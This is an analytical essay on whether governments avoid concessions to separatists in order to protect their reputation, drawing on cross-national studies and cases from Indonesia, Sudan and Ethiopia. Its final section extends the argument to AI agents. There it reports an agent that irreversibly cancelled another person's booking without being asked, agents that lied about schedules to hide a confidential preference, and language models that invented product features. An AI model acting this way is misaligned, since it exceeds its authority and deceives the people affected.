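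This fits poorly with the simple reputational argument. A government that wanted to look unyielding would have good reason to avoid concessions that leave the dispute unresolved, since they would damage its reputation without bringing a settlement. Perhaps other groups see a small concession to one faction as a tactic rather than a sign of weakness. If so, the damage to the government's reputation would depend on what it appeared to be trying to achieve.

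A divided movement also complicates a lottery settlement, because one faction could accept the draw while another rejects the result. The government might then lose the territory if it lost the draw and still face a rebellion if it won.

### The limits of counting ethnic groups

The number of ethnic groups is a rough measure of the challengers a government expects, because many groups do not want self-rule and others lack the means to fight for it. The count also does not reflect Walter's condition that groups must see their situations as similar. It is also fixed over time. Yugoslavia has eight groups in Walter's data, and Sambanis and colleagues had to keep that figure even after four republics had left.

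The first few challengers should also matter most, because in Kreps and Wilson's model additional challengers soon make almost no difference to the reputation a defender needs. Measuring the number of challengers on a logarithmic scale, which gives more weight to differences between small numbers, therefore fits the theory better. On that scale, Walter's own result is not statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

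A more basic problem is that the data include only groups that made demands. Suppose that governments with many potential challengers do fight to build a reputation, and that this deters the weaker groups. The groups that still make demands would then tend to be those with the least to fear from a war, and a government has good reason to offer them something. It could appear more generous than other governments because its reputation had deterred the weaker groups. The regressions allow for some differences in strength, but only with crude measures such as the size of the army and whether the group lives in one area. The positive coefficients in the new sample are therefore compatible with a reputational motive, though they do not support one.

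The data do not record governments' motives, which are hard to infer from their actions. For example, in the year-by-year analysis, governments made more concessions to movements whose territory contained oil or gas. They may have been trying to keep valuable regions by giving them more autonomy, or those regions may have had more bargaining power.

The detailed sample also has little data on independence, which was the subject of only 10 of its 303 concessions, while 242 concerned autonomy. Ten cases are far too few to show whether governments guard their reputation only when a region tries to leave altogether, as Moscow's treatment of Tatarstan and Chechnya suggests.

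No government in either dataset offered to draw lots, and the four-point scale has no category for a settlement whose outcome is uncertain. In 1988 Morocco agreed with the Sahrawi independence movement to hold a referendum on the future of Western Sahara. Sambanis and colleagues scored this as a concession of independence, although the Sahrawis could have lost the vote and it never took place. Under the same rule, a government that agreed to a lottery, whatever the odds, would presumably get the same score as one that granted independence.

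Autonomy is the closest common equivalent to a lottery, because it also gives the challenger something worth less than the whole stake. Governments have often granted it while other groups were watching, so they do not seem to treat every partial settlement as a dangerous precedent. But they can take autonomy back, and Sambanis and colleagues recorded 143 cases of governments restricting it. A government that lost a binding lottery over independence could not take back what it had conceded.

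## Cross-national data on whether concessions bring new demands

Governments concede to separatists more often than the reputational argument would suggest, but other groups that see these concessions may later make demands of their own. Walter (2006), in *Information, Uncertainty, and the Decision to Secede*, tested this with data on all ethnic groups from 1940 to 2000. A group was significantly more likely to seek self-determination if its government had already conceded to other separatists. It was also more likely to do so if the government had few potential challengers left, and so had less reason to protect a reputation.

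According to Bormann and Savun, the 2006 article measured only armed challenges, while Walter's 2009 book, *Reputation and Civil War*, considered peaceful and armed challenges together and again found that concessions encouraged them. They write in their main text that the article counted concessions to peaceful groups, but in a footnote that it counted only concessions to violent ones. The difference matters because later research suggests that concessions to peaceful groups and concessions to violent groups have different effects.

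### Null results from the years around and after the Cold War's end

*Do Ethnic Dominoes Fall?* (Forsberg 2013) examines territorial concessions worldwide from 1989 to 2004. Forsberg thought a concession might spread conflict by inspiring other groups at home and abroad, or by signalling that the government would yield to others too (the information effect). She found no evidence of a domino effect within countries or across borders.

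Her dissertation, *Neighbors at Risk*, defines these concessions as grants of autonomy or independence, and examines whether other groups then pursue similar demands violently. Bormann and Savun add that Forsberg counted only concessions that followed an armed rebellion. If seeing rebels rewarded encourages other groups to fight, these concessions should have had the largest effect. But new separatist wars are rare, and 16 years is a short period for detecting a change in their frequency. Walter's data covered about 60 years.

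Nilsson's *Turning Weakness into Strength* (2010), sometimes cited alongside Forsberg, covers every pairing of a government and a rebel group in internal armed conflicts from 1989 to 2003. Nilsson found that a weak rebel group was more likely to reach a negotiated settlement when more parties were fighting, although a government worried about its reputation should be less willing to settle with a weak group while others are watching. Nilsson did not test whether other groups rebelled after a settlement, so the study answers a different question from Forsberg's.

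More recent research on rebel groups that use terrorism has the same limitation. *Reputation and Restraint*, by Kalin, Pearson and Lounsbery, covers 88 pairings of a government and such a group between 1980 and 2011. The two sides held formal talks in 31.7 percent of the years in the data. That figure is somewhat inflated because the data include years without fighting only if talks took place in them.

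Kalin and colleagues expected a government to negotiate less when more terrorist groups were active in its country. Their models instead estimate slightly more talks, although the effect is mostly indistinguishable from zero. Governments that vow never to negotiate with terrorists often do so anyway, and facing several groups doesn't seem to stop them.

The character of the group mattered more. Governments were more likely to talk to groups that provided public services. They were also more likely to talk to groups with a political party, as long as those groups had killed few civilians. The published estimates suggest that the advantage of having a party disappears at roughly 100 to 170 civilian deaths. If other groups know that a government chooses whom to talk to in this way, they may see talks as a response to one group's conduct and support, and learn little about the government's resolve.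 But talks are a smaller step than a concession, and these data don't show how other groups interpreted them.

### Concessions after fighting and in peacetime

Bormann and Savun tried to explain why Walter and Forsberg disagreed. They argued that a group will copy a strategy only if it has seen that strategy work. A concession to rebels shows that rebellion can succeed, but a concession to a peaceful movement does not. They also expected only groups with a grievance to respond, meaning those with neither autonomy nor a share in the national government.

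The data cover 296 concessions to ethnic groups, drawn from 723 groups in 120 countries between 1946 and 2013. Countries with only two groups are left out because no third group could be watching. Some concessions gave a group regional autonomy, others brought it into the national government (power-sharing), and only nine did both. Most concessions went to groups that had not rebelled.

The researchers counted a change in a group's political status as a concession, whether or not the group had demanded it. They then checked whether other groups in the country started a territorial civil war, defined as fighting that killed at least 25 people in a year and followed two years without fighting between the same sides.

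The table gives their estimates as odds. A value of 1 means that a group was as likely to rebel just after a concession to another group as it would have been without that concession.

| Concession to another group | Odds of rebellion multiplied by | 95 percent range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomy after fighting | 3.6 | 1.5 to 8.8 |
| Autonomy in peacetime | 0.7 | 0.2 to 3.5 |
| Power-sharing after fighting | 7.3 | 2.4 to 22 |
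| Power-sharing in peacetime | 0.8 | 0.1 to 5.2 |

Rebellions by other groups became more common after governments made concessions to rebels, but not after peacetime concessions. But the peacetime estimates are so imprecise that they are compatible with a large increase. For autonomy, the difference between the two kinds of concession is statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that concessions after fighting cannot be the safer kind. A standard measure of model fit that penalises complexity is also slightly better for the model that treats all autonomy concessions alike.

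The evidence is stronger on which groups respond. In the first year after another group won autonomy by fighting, the yearly risk of rebellion rose by a little over 2.5 percentage points for groups with neither autonomy nor a place in the national government. The estimates imply that their odds of rebelling rose about fifteenfold. Groups that already had autonomy or a share in government showed no increase.

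The effect fades to almost nothing within ten years, but much of this fading follows from an assumption in the model. Bormann and Savun assumed that the influence of a concession halves every three years, so only a tenth of it remains after ten years. They report similar results with other rates of decay. Under their main assumption, the extra risk for one such group adds up to roughly 6 percentage points over the decade. Governments in the data excluded four groups on average, so every four typical concessions after a war might lead to about one additional rebellion.

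Part of this increase may come from the war that preceded the concession. Bormann and Savun compare groups that saw a concession after fighting with groups that saw no concession, many of which had not seen a recent war. They control for other wars in the past year, but a war could unsettle a country for longer. Bormann and Jesse Hammond found earlier that civil wars can spread to other groups. A government at the end of a war needs to know whether conceding is riskier than continuing to refuse, and the table does not include that comparison.

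The outcome of the war also seems to affect whether other groups rebel. No other group in the data followed rebels who won and gained autonomy into rebellion, but the risk of further rebellions rose strongly when the government won and granted autonomy anyway. This fits the information effect, because a defeated government's concession shows mainly that its opponent was strong, while a government that concedes after winning had a choice. Bormann and Savun suggest instead that a government that concedes after winning shows other groups that fighting brings gains even if they lose. Both explanations rest on few cases.

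Their results also help explain Forsberg's. The increase in rebellion after autonomy concessions occurred mostly before 1990, a period her data barely cover. The increase after power-sharing occurred only after 1990, but she did not study power-sharing. She also did not separate groups with a grievance from the rest.

The models give some support to Walter's view that challengers expect more resistance from a government that has many of them to deter. If the number of groups had no effect on how many rebellions a country experienced, doubling the number of groups would halve each group's risk of rebelling. In Bormann and Savun's main autonomy model, doubling it lowers each group's odds of rebelling by about 79 percent. Deterrence may explain the larger drop, but groups in countries with many of them may also be weaker in ways the model does not capture.

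### India before and after the late 1960s

Bormann and Savun illustrate their argument with India. In the 1950s, several largely peaceful movements sought states for speakers of their own languages. Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru's government conceded only to moderate leaders who rejected violence. Other language groups then made similar demands but did not organise armed rebellions.

In the late 1960s, Prime Minister Indira Gandhi began negotiating with extremists to weaken moderate rivals in her own Congress Party. Violent movements for autonomy then spread across several north-eastern states. In 1989 a rebel leader from the Bodo people said that the government "agrees to negotiate only with those groups that show their force", and named three armed movements that had won accords.

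The two periods differ in more than the government's policy. The early movements were in the Hindu heartland and wanted new state borders within India, while some of those in the north-east wanted to leave India. The violence in the north-east also began before Gandhi was in power. The Nagas took up arms in the 1950s, under Nehru, and got their state after years of fighting. The Bodo leader's remark is still unusually direct evidence, because he described learning from concessions to others. But he drew a lesson about which method worked and did not say that the government lacked resolve.

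### Peaceful demands that the data leave out

Nehru's concessions in India brought new demands, but the groups making them stayed peaceful. Bormann and Savun's outcome measure, which counts rebellions, would therefore not include these demands. Bormann and Savun acknowledge that peacetime concessions may encourage further demands for self-determination.

Walter expects some of those demands to become violent later. A government that concedes freely may attract so many requests that it eventually refuses one, and the disappointed group may rebel. Bormann and Savun would have counted such a rebellion if it came soon enough, and their peacetime estimates show no sign of an increase. They would still have missed demands that the government granted or that the group dropped after a refusal.

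Cederman, Hug and Wucherpfennig (2015), in *Autonomy, Secession and Conflict*, criticise research on separatism for confusing demands with armed conflict. In their model, a group considers fighting only if the government has not fully met its demand. Concessions could therefore lead to many more demands without causing a war, if the government met them all.

Demands and wars may also have different causes. According to Inkstick's *Struggle for Self Determination Part II*, Germann and Sambanis found that groups that had lost autonomy were quite likely to claim self-determination peacefully. Groups shut out of national politics more often sought access to it than a separate state, but when they did claim self-determination, the claim was much more likely to end in war. The excluded groups that rebelled in Bormann and Savun's data may therefore not be the ones most likely to make a peaceful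 request.

Cederman and colleagues also note that governments consider the likely reaction when choosing when to concede. If they grant autonomy in peacetime mainly where other groups are calm, these concessions will look safer than they are, and if they concede after a war mainly when several groups are restless, postwar concessions will look more dangerous than they are. Both tendencies would exaggerate the contrast in the table.

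One remedy is to find differences in autonomy unrelated to the expected reaction. In related work, three of these researchers and Andreas Schädel used the difference between French and British colonial approaches to regional autonomy. The same method might help measure the effect on onlookers, but only in former colonies.

### Ransoms and later kidnappings

Kidnapping for ransom is a useful comparison because the same kind of demand recurs often. Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why Concessions Should Not Be Made to Terrorist Kidnappers*, compared three sets of countries that differed in how often they made concessions. They estimated that successful negotiations by terrorists led to 64 to 87 percent more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the set of countries. For 1978 to 2013, the estimates were 26 to 57 percent.

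Mellon, Bergen and Sterman (2017), in *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?*, found that kidnappers did not disproportionately take citizens of countries that make concessions. The two results are compatible, because ransoms may make kidnapping more attractive in general while kidnappers seize whatever foreigners they can find, with little regard for nationality. One country's refusal would then do little to protect its own citizens, even if refusal by every country would reduce kidnapping.

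Ransoms probably have a larger effect than territorial concessions, because the money can finance the next kidnapping and a kidnapping is far easier to organise than a rebellion. A peaceful request for a lottery would be easier still. The kidnapping results are therefore a reason to worry about the payoff effect, since rewarding a demand that is easy to make may bring many more.

### Whether states judge resolve by past conduct

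Scholars of international relations have argued for decades about whether governments draw conclusions from one another's past retreats. In *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), Jonathan Mercer drew on psychological research to argue that people tend to attribute behaviour they dislike to the other side's character and behaviour they welcome to its circumstances. An adversary that stands firm therefore tends to gain a reputation for resolve, but one that backs down tends not to gain a reputation for weakness, because observers think it had no choice. Mercer found support for this in crises between the European powers before the First World War.

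If separatists think the same way, fighting one challenger could give a government a reputation for resolve, but conceding would not give it a reputation for weakness, because other groups would welcome the concession and attribute it to the situation. They would then learn little about the government's resolve from a concession or a lottery.

Daryl Press argued in *Calculating Credibility* (2005) that leaders in a crisis judge a threat by the other side's power and its interest in the issue, and pay little attention to its record of carrying out threats. One of his cases was the Berlin crises of 1958 to 1961, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev repeatedly set deadlines for the Western powers and let them pass. American and British officials still took his threats more seriously over time, as Soviet nuclear strength grew.

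Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo replied in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015) that studying crises is the wrong way to look for the effect, because a reputation for resolve should mostly work earlier, by discouraging others from starting a dispute. By the time a crisis begins, the challenger has already considered the defender's record and decided to go ahead, so officials have less reason to discuss it. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo used data on disputes between states and found that countries that had backed down before were more likely to face new challenges.

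Their objection is strong, and research on separatists has a similar problem, because groups deterred from making a demand do not appear in a list of demands. However, a country that backs down may also be weak or exposed in ways that attract challengers regardless of its reputation, and statistical controls can only partly account for this.

Evidence from disputes between states may also apply imperfectly to disputes within them. Two foreign crises can involve very different interests, so a state's retreat in one may be of little help in predicting what it will do in the next. Regions of the same country face the same government over similar stakes, so they should learn more from its past conduct. But they would still have reason to consider its army and its interest in their own region before deciding whether to challenge it.

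### What this implies for the timing of a lottery

None of these studies includes a settlement by lottery, so any application to one is an inference. A draw that both sides agree to before any fighting is most like autonomy granted in peacetime, because no other group sees a rebellion rewarded. Such a draw would probably not lead other groups to take up arms, based on Bormann and Savun's estimates, but the range around those estimates is wide enough to leave this uncertain. A draw offered to end a rebellion looks riskier, because rebellions became more common after concessions of that kind.

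The comparison with autonomy is imperfect because a challenger that wins the draw might gain full independence. In Bormann and Savun's data, larger territorial concessions were more likely to spread rebellion, though only in the first year. A challenger that loses the draw could also rebel, a risk that a study of onlookers does not measure.

An early draw could still bring further peaceful requests, as Nehru's concessions did. In the earlier example with five challengers, the defender would lose more from a single additional request than it had gained by drawing lots, even if nobody rebelled. The results on armed conflict are more reassuring for a government that mainly wants to avoid war than for one that mainly wants to keep its territory.

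A government planning to offer a draw could first try to reduce the grievances of other groups. Giving them autonomy might not help. In Bormann and Savun's data, groups with autonomy were somewhat more likely to rebel, possibly because autonomy gave them the means to organise. Including them in the national government looks more promising, because excluded groups had about three times the odds of rebelling even when they had seen no concession to anyone else.

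## Cases in which governments accepted an uncertain settlement

Several governments have let voters or arbitrators decide who would hold a province, though none seems to have drawn lots for one in modern times. An independence referendum is like a lottery in that the whole territory goes to one side, and a government that agrees to honour the result accepts some chance of losing. Binding arbitration is similar when the arbitrators must choose between two claims.

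Voters and arbitrators, unlike a random draw, decide for reasons that other people can often work out in advance. The parties can also influence them through campaigning or intimidation, which would not change the odds of a fair draw. The table gives the share of voters who favoured a new state in seven referendums.

| Referendum | Share in favour |
| --- | --- |
| Scotland, 2014 | 44.7% |
| Quebec, 1995 | 49.4% |
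| Montenegro, 2006 (55% needed) | 55.5% |
| East Timor, 1999 | 78.5% |
| Bougainville, 2019 | about 98% |
| Sidama (a state within Ethiopia), 2019 | 98.5% |
| South Sudan, 2011 | 98.8% |

The votes in Scotland, Quebec and Montenegro were fairly close to lotteries. The other four followed wars or violent unrest, and a well-informed observer could have predicted which side would win.

### Why governments agree after long wars

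The political scientist Kentaro Fujikawa studied five cases in which a government promised separatists a vote after years of fighting them: Western Sahara, Eritrea, East Timor, Bougainville and South Sudan. *Ultimate Concessions?*, in India's World, summarises the study, published in 2025. Each government had a motive for making peace, such as exhaustion, foreign pressure or an alliance with the rebels, but it also needed a way to convince itself that the risk was justified. Governments told themselves that the territory was marginal, that democracy required a vote, or that the vote would not end in independence.

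Governments that accepted such votes often believed they could still avoid secession. Morocco planned to influence the outcome in Western Sahara by administrative and demographic means. Papua New Guinea kept the vote in Bougainville non-binding, and Sudan hoped to use a six-year delay to prevent secession. Ethiopia's new leaders, however, were allies of the Eritrean rebels and genuinely supported the vote there. According to a 2025 British International Studies Association (BISA) conference abstract, Western governments acting as mediators backed referendum clauses when they hoped that secession would not necessarily follow.

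Mistaken confidence can make a government more willing to accept a vote than a lottery. In the earlier example with five challengers, a war over a stake worth 100 was worth 50 to the defender. A vote that the defender had a 20 percent chance of winning would be worth only 20, so the defender should refuse it. If it wrongly put its chance at 80 percent, it would agree. Nobody can make this mistake about a lottery with published odds. The defender might therefore accept the vote but reject a lottery that gave it a 40 percent chance. Other challengers would learn little from its agreement to the vote about whether it would knowingly gamble with territory.

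### Agreed and unilateral votes

Germann (2022), in *Pax Populi?*, examined 106 referendums on autonomy or independence held between 1945 and 2012. Germann counted a vote as mutually agreed if the central government and leading representatives of the minority both publicly supported it, including its terms. By this test, 45 were mutually agreed and 61 were unilateral.

In the year of an agreed vote and the year after, the risk of a new separatist war was about 2 percentage points lower than otherwise. After a unilateral vote, it was about 11 points higher. Agreed votes held during a war made the war 44 points more likely to end, but there were only six such votes.

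Germann acknowledges that the two sides are more likely to agree on a vote when the risk of war is already low. The statistical models allow for lasting differences between disputes, but a sudden improvement in relations could produce both the agreement and the peace. Only 11 of the 45 agreed votes concerned secession. At least five of those took place in Soviet republics after the failed coup of August 1991, when, according to Germann's coding notes, independence was "there for the taking". The finding therefore comes mostly from votes in which the government risked losing less than a whole province or had already lost control of one.

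According to Germann, people accept a bad result more readily when they think the procedure was fair. In a survey experiment, English respondents were much more willing to accept a Scottish vote for independence if the British government had agreed to the referendum. Scots thought a referendum was fair either way, so agreement mattered most to the side that stood to lose territory. People tend to judge a procedure by whether it is impartial and whether it gives those affected a say. A lottery is impartial but gives them no say in the result, so losers might accept it less readily than a vote.

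These results concern war in the same dispute and do not show whether other groups made demands of their own. Case histories can help answer that question because they record the order of events, and a demand made before a vote cannot be a reaction to its result. But a few cases, chosen because the government accepted a settlement, cannot show how often other groups respond or what would have happened if the government had refused.

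### East Timor, Aceh and Papua

Indonesia invaded East Timor, a former Portuguese colony, in 1975. In January 1999 President B. J. Habibie's government offered the territory autonomy, or independence if its people rejected autonomy. They rejected it in a vote on 30 August. The army and its militias then killed nearly 2,000 civilians and destroyed much of the territory's infrastructure, before foreign pressure forced Indonesia to withdraw.

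Smith (2020) writes in *Liberal and Illiberal Peace-building in East Timor and Papua* that neither Habibie nor the military chief, Wiranto, foresaw East Timor voting against Indonesia. Australia's ambassador at the time gives a similar account in The Strategist's *The myths of Australia's role in East Timorese independence* (2020). Two months before the ballot, the ambassador expected about 70 percent to choose independence, while senior Indonesian ministers relied on false reports from soldiers and Timorese who favoured integration.

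Unlike a lottery, the vote also had a margin, which mattered because Indonesia's People's Consultative Assembly still had to approve the result. People in Jakarta had discussed withholding approval if the vote was close, on the grounds that the United Nations was biased.

Fears that East Timor would set a precedent were public from the start. Brahney's press survey, *East Timor* (1999), quotes a pro-government Jakarta newspaper hoping in early February that the territory would not encourage separatists in Aceh and Irian Jaya, as Indonesia then called Papua. The Australian government shared this worry and at first did not want East Timor to become independent.

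The Indonesian government could readily argue that East Timor was an exception. Crouch (2010), in *Resolving the Separatist Challenge in Aceh*, explains that Indonesia saw itself as the heir to the Dutch East Indies, which included Aceh but not East Timor. Papua had also been Dutch, and the United Nations had accepted Indonesia's claim to it in 1969 but never accepted the annexation of East Timor.

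Other regions made demands anyway, soon after the offer. Human Rights Watch (1999) dates the movement for a similar referendum in Aceh to late January. According to Inside Indonesia's *Whither Aceh?*, participants at a conference in Banda Aceh, the provincial capital, formulated the demand in February, and the organisers founded a group to campaign for it. That same month, six months before East Timor voted, 100 Papuan leaders met Habibie during discussions about regional autonomy and asked for independence, which he apparently had not anticipated.

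The result gave the campaign in Aceh more momentum. In November, an estimated 500,000 to a million people rallied in Banda Aceh, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The next battle for Indonesia* (1999).

Aspinall and Berger (2001), in *The break-up of Indonesia?*, trace the independence movements in East Timor, Aceh and Papua largely to state violence under President Suharto, whose resignation in May 1998 allowed people to protest. Within a week, human rights groups in Aceh were publicising the army's abuses, and in July Papuans demonstrated for independence. These grievances predated the offer to East Timor, which probably helped turn them into a demand for a referendum. Aspinall and Berger also mention calls for independence in Riau and Bali, where it had never had much support.

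The Indonesian government did not repeat the offer. Habibie's successor, Abdurrahman Wahid, said he supported a vote in Aceh, but he would not agree to put independence on the ballot. The army and many members of parliament opposed any vote. Human Rights Watch (2000) reported that by November 2000 security forces were shooting at people travelling to another rally in Banda Aceh. In Papua, Wahid allowed the nationalist flag and helped pay for a large congress, but the army later cracked down. In 2001 special forces assassinated the Papuan independence leader Theys Eluay.

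The war in Aceh ended in 2005 with autonomy and no vote on independence. In E-International Relations' *Interview* (2021), Fujikawa attributes this to Jakarta's concern about the war's long-term cost and the rebels' belief that other countries would guarantee their autonomy.

The timing of Jakarta's decision to let East Timor vote is hard to reconcile with Walter's argument that it had fought there mainly to warn other minorities. Fujikawa's earlier article, *Drifting between accommodation and repression* (2017), finds that reputation alone cannot explain Jakarta's later policy in Aceh and Papua either, because that policy also depended on what the president wanted and who could block it. The ambassador doubts that any other Indonesian president would have made Habibie's offer. Smith adds that giving up East Timor helped the army secure freedom to act elsewhere, so the concession may have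 made later governments less flexible.

### Bougainville and the two Sudans

Papua New Guinea promised Bougainville a referendum in the 2001 agreement that formally ended a long war on the island. The result was never much in doubt, but the government had kept the final decision for the national parliament, so it was uncertain whether the government would act on the vote. A 2025 University of Tartu review describes Bougainville as still striving for independence.

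The precedent is limited because another province that asked for Bougainville's terms would gain only a non-binding vote. New Ireland and East New Britain have sought more autonomy, but neither has obtained a referendum on independence. No other province had fought a comparable war, so it is hard to tell whether the weak terms discouraged other provinces from seeking a referendum or whether few would have sought one anyway.

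Sudan's government accepted the principle of a vote on southern independence in 2002 and signed a full peace agreement in 2005. Its leaders had reason to fear a precedent, because people from the Nuba Mountains and Blue Nile, north of the proposed border, had fought alongside the southern rebels. The agreement offered those areas only "popular consultations" about their place within Sudan. War returned to both in 2011, the year the south seceded. Disputes over disarmament and a local election had helped to start the fighting, so the southern vote was at most one cause. In 2017 a rebel faction in the Nuba Mountains demanded self-determination.

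South Sudan's referendum did show what southerners wanted. *Serving peace and democracy?* (Fujikawa, 2020) argues that the votes in Eritrea, East Timor and South Sudan helped to resolve the original conflicts because they expressed the population's wishes in numbers. A lottery could not have expressed those wishes. The votes had less effect on peace inside the new states, and South Sudan fell into civil war in 2013.

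The two Sudanese sides also disagreed over the boundaries of Abyei, a border area whose residents were to vote on joining the south. After fighting there in 2008, they took the dispute to a tribunal at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, though neither could be confident of the outcome. In 2009 the tribunal drew a smaller area than the south wanted. It left out the Heglig oil field but included the heartland of the Ngok Dinka, who mostly favoured the south. Both sides accepted the ruling.

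The tribunal had divided the stake, which a lottery for the whole would not have done. Arbitrators did something similar in 1999 with Brčko, a town claimed by both halves of Bosnia, by creating a self-governing district that formally belongs to both. A government that dislikes all-or-nothing risks may therefore find arbitration safer than a lottery.

The narrow legal question also helped to limit the precedent. The tribunal had to identify the land of nine Ngok Dinka chiefdoms that the colonial authorities had transferred to Kordofan in 1905, a test that no other group in Sudan could meet. But the award did not settle who would own Abyei. The vote planned for 2011 never took place, because the sides disagreed about whether Misseriya herders, who bring their cattle there each year, could take part. Sudan's army seized the main town in May 2011.

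### The Sidama vote in Ethiopia

Ethiopia's constitution gives every ethnic group the same right to form its own state within the federation. Once the group's council approves the request by a two-thirds majority, the government has a year to organise a referendum. The Sidama, the largest of more than 50 ethnic groups in a southern region, made their request in July 2018. Statehood was a smaller stake than independence, but it included Hawassa, the regional capital.

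Few people doubted how the Sidama would vote on forming their own state within Ethiopia, but it was uncertain whether the government would let them vote, because other groups in the region could make the same request. The government missed the July 2019 deadline for the vote, and dozens of people died in the clashes that followed. The vote took place in November, and Sidama became a state in 2020.

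By then around ten other zones in the region had asked for states of their own. Wolayta, one of the largest, asked in December 2018, almost a year before the Sidama voted. As in Indonesia, other groups did not wait for the result. A new prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, had also relaxed political controls in 2018, which would have encouraged demands in any case.

The government tried to contain the demands by grouping zones into joint states. Voters approved a south-western state in 2021, and a vote in 2023 led to another that included Wolayta. The remaining zones became a third. Many people in Wolayta had wanted a state of their own, and in 2020 security forces killed more than a dozen people there during protests over the arrest of local leaders. Grouping reduced the number of new states, but the old southern region still broke up, as a government worried about precedent would have feared.

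### Whether a special case stays special

People in Aceh and Papua asked for a referendum despite East Timor's unusual history, but that history made it easier for Indonesia to refuse them. Foreign governments that had pressed Indonesia over East Timor accepted its claim to Papua, and Smith considers this lack of outside pressure one of the main reasons the Papuans got no vote. Griffiths's argument that administrative status limits a precedent may therefore be more accurate about the demands governments can refuse than about the demands other groups will make.

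Other groups can also learn from an exception what to argue. In 2000 the Papuan congress rejected the 1969 consultation through which Indonesia had taken over Papua, in effect claiming that Papua's incorporation was as illegitimate as East Timor's.

Ethiopia's government had no such distinction to rely on, and it created three more states after Sidama. The lack of that distinction does not explain the whole difference, because Ethiopian groups were also asking for something smaller, and the constitution entitled them to it.

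Campaigners in Aceh adopted the idea of a referendum within weeks of the Indonesian government's offer to East Timor, while the government was still working out how to hold one there. A government that wanted to limit lotteries to one region would therefore have to announce the limit, and the reason for it, when it made the offer.

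## Whether the argument holds for AI agents

AI agents, programs that act for a person or organisation with little supervision, already compete for places that only one party can have. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) describes a widely reported case from August 2026 in which a man asked his agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent did so by cancelling another member's reservation. He had not asked for that, and the agent could not undo it.

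An agent that holds such places may meet the same demand hundreds of times. Suppose a university laboratory's agent holds 300 overnight bookings on a shared supercomputer, and 300 other agents each want a different one. Each booking runs one simulation, which is useless if it stops halfway, so the parties cannot split a booking. A challenger can contest a booking at a hearing before the computing centre's panel, which takes the place of war in this example.

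The payoffs here are the same as in the earlier example with five challengers. A hearing is worth 50 to the defender and, after its cost of 40, minus 10 to the challenger. A lottery that gives the challenger the same 30 percent chance of winning is worth 70 to the defender and 30 to the challenger.

Hammond, Chan, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, would count every such hearing as conflict. They use the word for any outcome between agents with partly opposed interests that could have been better for one side without being worse for the other. They also warn that more capable agents may not avoid conflict, because their goals would still be opposed. They name Clifton's 2020 research agenda on cooperation and conflict as a close forerunner.

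The laboratory's agent has a reputational reason to refuse draws only if Walter's four conditions hold. The disputes must repeat and resemble one another, and other agents must be able to observe the defender's conduct but be unsure of its resolve.

### Hundreds of challengers

The disputes clearly repeat, but their number helps the case for refusal less than one might expect. If the agent fought only the first challenger and drew lots with any who still appeared, refusing would be worthwhile if it deterred one later challenger in 450. If the agent instead followed the stricter rule of fighting everyone who appears, it would have to deter more than 40 percent of them, compared with 50 percent when there were five challengers. Adding more challengers hardly lowers that figure, because each fight leaves the agent 20 worse off than a draw would, and each deterred challenger leaves it only 30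 better off.

In Kreps and Wilson's model, a long series does make challengers easier to deter. With 50 rounds left, they stay out if they think there is even a one-in-a-million chance that the defender refuses on principle to settle by lottery. With five rounds left, they must think the chance is about 24 percent.

That result requires challengers to decide one after another, each knowing what happened to the previous one. Three hundred agents could send their demands within the same second, and the defender's response to one would then come too late to deter the others. The defender could influence them only through what it had done or announced beforehand.

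The challengers may also have a single owner. A stranger stands to gain 30 from a draw or lose 10 from a hearing, so if it is unsure which it will get, it should come forward when the chance of a draw is above 25 percent. An owner of all 300 challengers can send one to find out. If a draw for the first means draws for the rest, the test is worthwhile when the chance is above about 0.1 percent. Kreps and Wilson's defender would fight every early challenge, so there would be no such chance. But human defenders often conceded to the first challenger in experiments, and in another experiment a single long-run opponent challenged more often than strangers did.

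### What one copy reveals about the others

The bookings are interchangeable, so a challenger can easily see that another agent's dispute resembled its own. The defenders may be interchangeable too. Hammond and colleagues point out that developers derive many systems from the same base model, which may help those systems reason about one another.

Suppose an observer gives an agent a 50 percent chance of being committed and is 90 percent sure that two copies of it follow the same policy. If one copy concedes, the observer should lower its estimate for the other copy to 5 percent, even though that copy has done nothing.

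A concession can therefore harm people who had no part in it. A laboratory with one booking has no later challengers to deter and should draw lots. But if a thousand such laboratories use the same agent, each draw encourages demands on the others. The laboratories would be better off as a group if every copy of the agent refused, but each would prefer that its own copy agree to draw lots. The developer who sets the agent's default conduct is then the only party with a reason to protect the agent's reputation.

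But how much one copy reveals depends on its instructions. Taraz and colleagues built a simulated company in which agents assign four employees to two tasks. Two of the employees have said in private messages, which their agents can read, that they refuse to work with a colleague called Bob. Among agents running on seven open-weight models, 71 percent revealed this preference when the instructions did not mention confidentiality, and 1 percent did when given a strict confidentiality instruction. An observer who knows only which model an agent runs on should be cautious about predicting what it will do.

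### What the record contains

Observers of governments often disagree about whether a concession took place, as Walter and Sambanis did for most of the movements they both scored. A log of an agent's replies, with their times and terms, would be harder to dispute. But the agent's owner normally keeps that log and, to look tough, could publish the fights and hide the lottery draws. The computing centre could keep a complete record, since every transfer of a booking goes through it.

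The reasons agents gave in such a record would be less reliable than their actions. In the simulated company, 135 of 140 agents with a moderate confidentiality instruction tried to keep their employee away from Bob. Of these, 107 either made false claims about the tasks or the schedule or presented a true but minor consideration as their real reason, though nobody had told them to deceive. An agent that refused a draw because it feared later demands might well give a different reason.

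A record also deters only those challengers that take it into account. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, simulated an online marketplace in which language models wrote product listings. Under competitive pressure, the models invented product features in 63 to 80 percent of listings, even when instructed to be honest. They did this much less once lying lowered their rating and sales, but only when a short note after each fall in the rating prompted them to reconsider what they had done. Telling them the reputation rule in advance did not have the same effect.

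That study concerns a seller's rating for honesty. If the finding also applies to resolve, a challenger might overlook a defender's record of fighting unless the challenger's owner had set it up to check.

### Testing an agent without fighting it

Walter's last condition is the hardest for AI agents to meet because a challenger may be able to run a copy of the defender's model, which a separatist movement cannot do with its government. The challenger could present the same dispute to the copy hundreds of times for much less than a hearing would cost. If the copy refused a draw in each of 300 trials, the challenger could be 95 percent confident that the copy would accept one less than 1 percent of the time.

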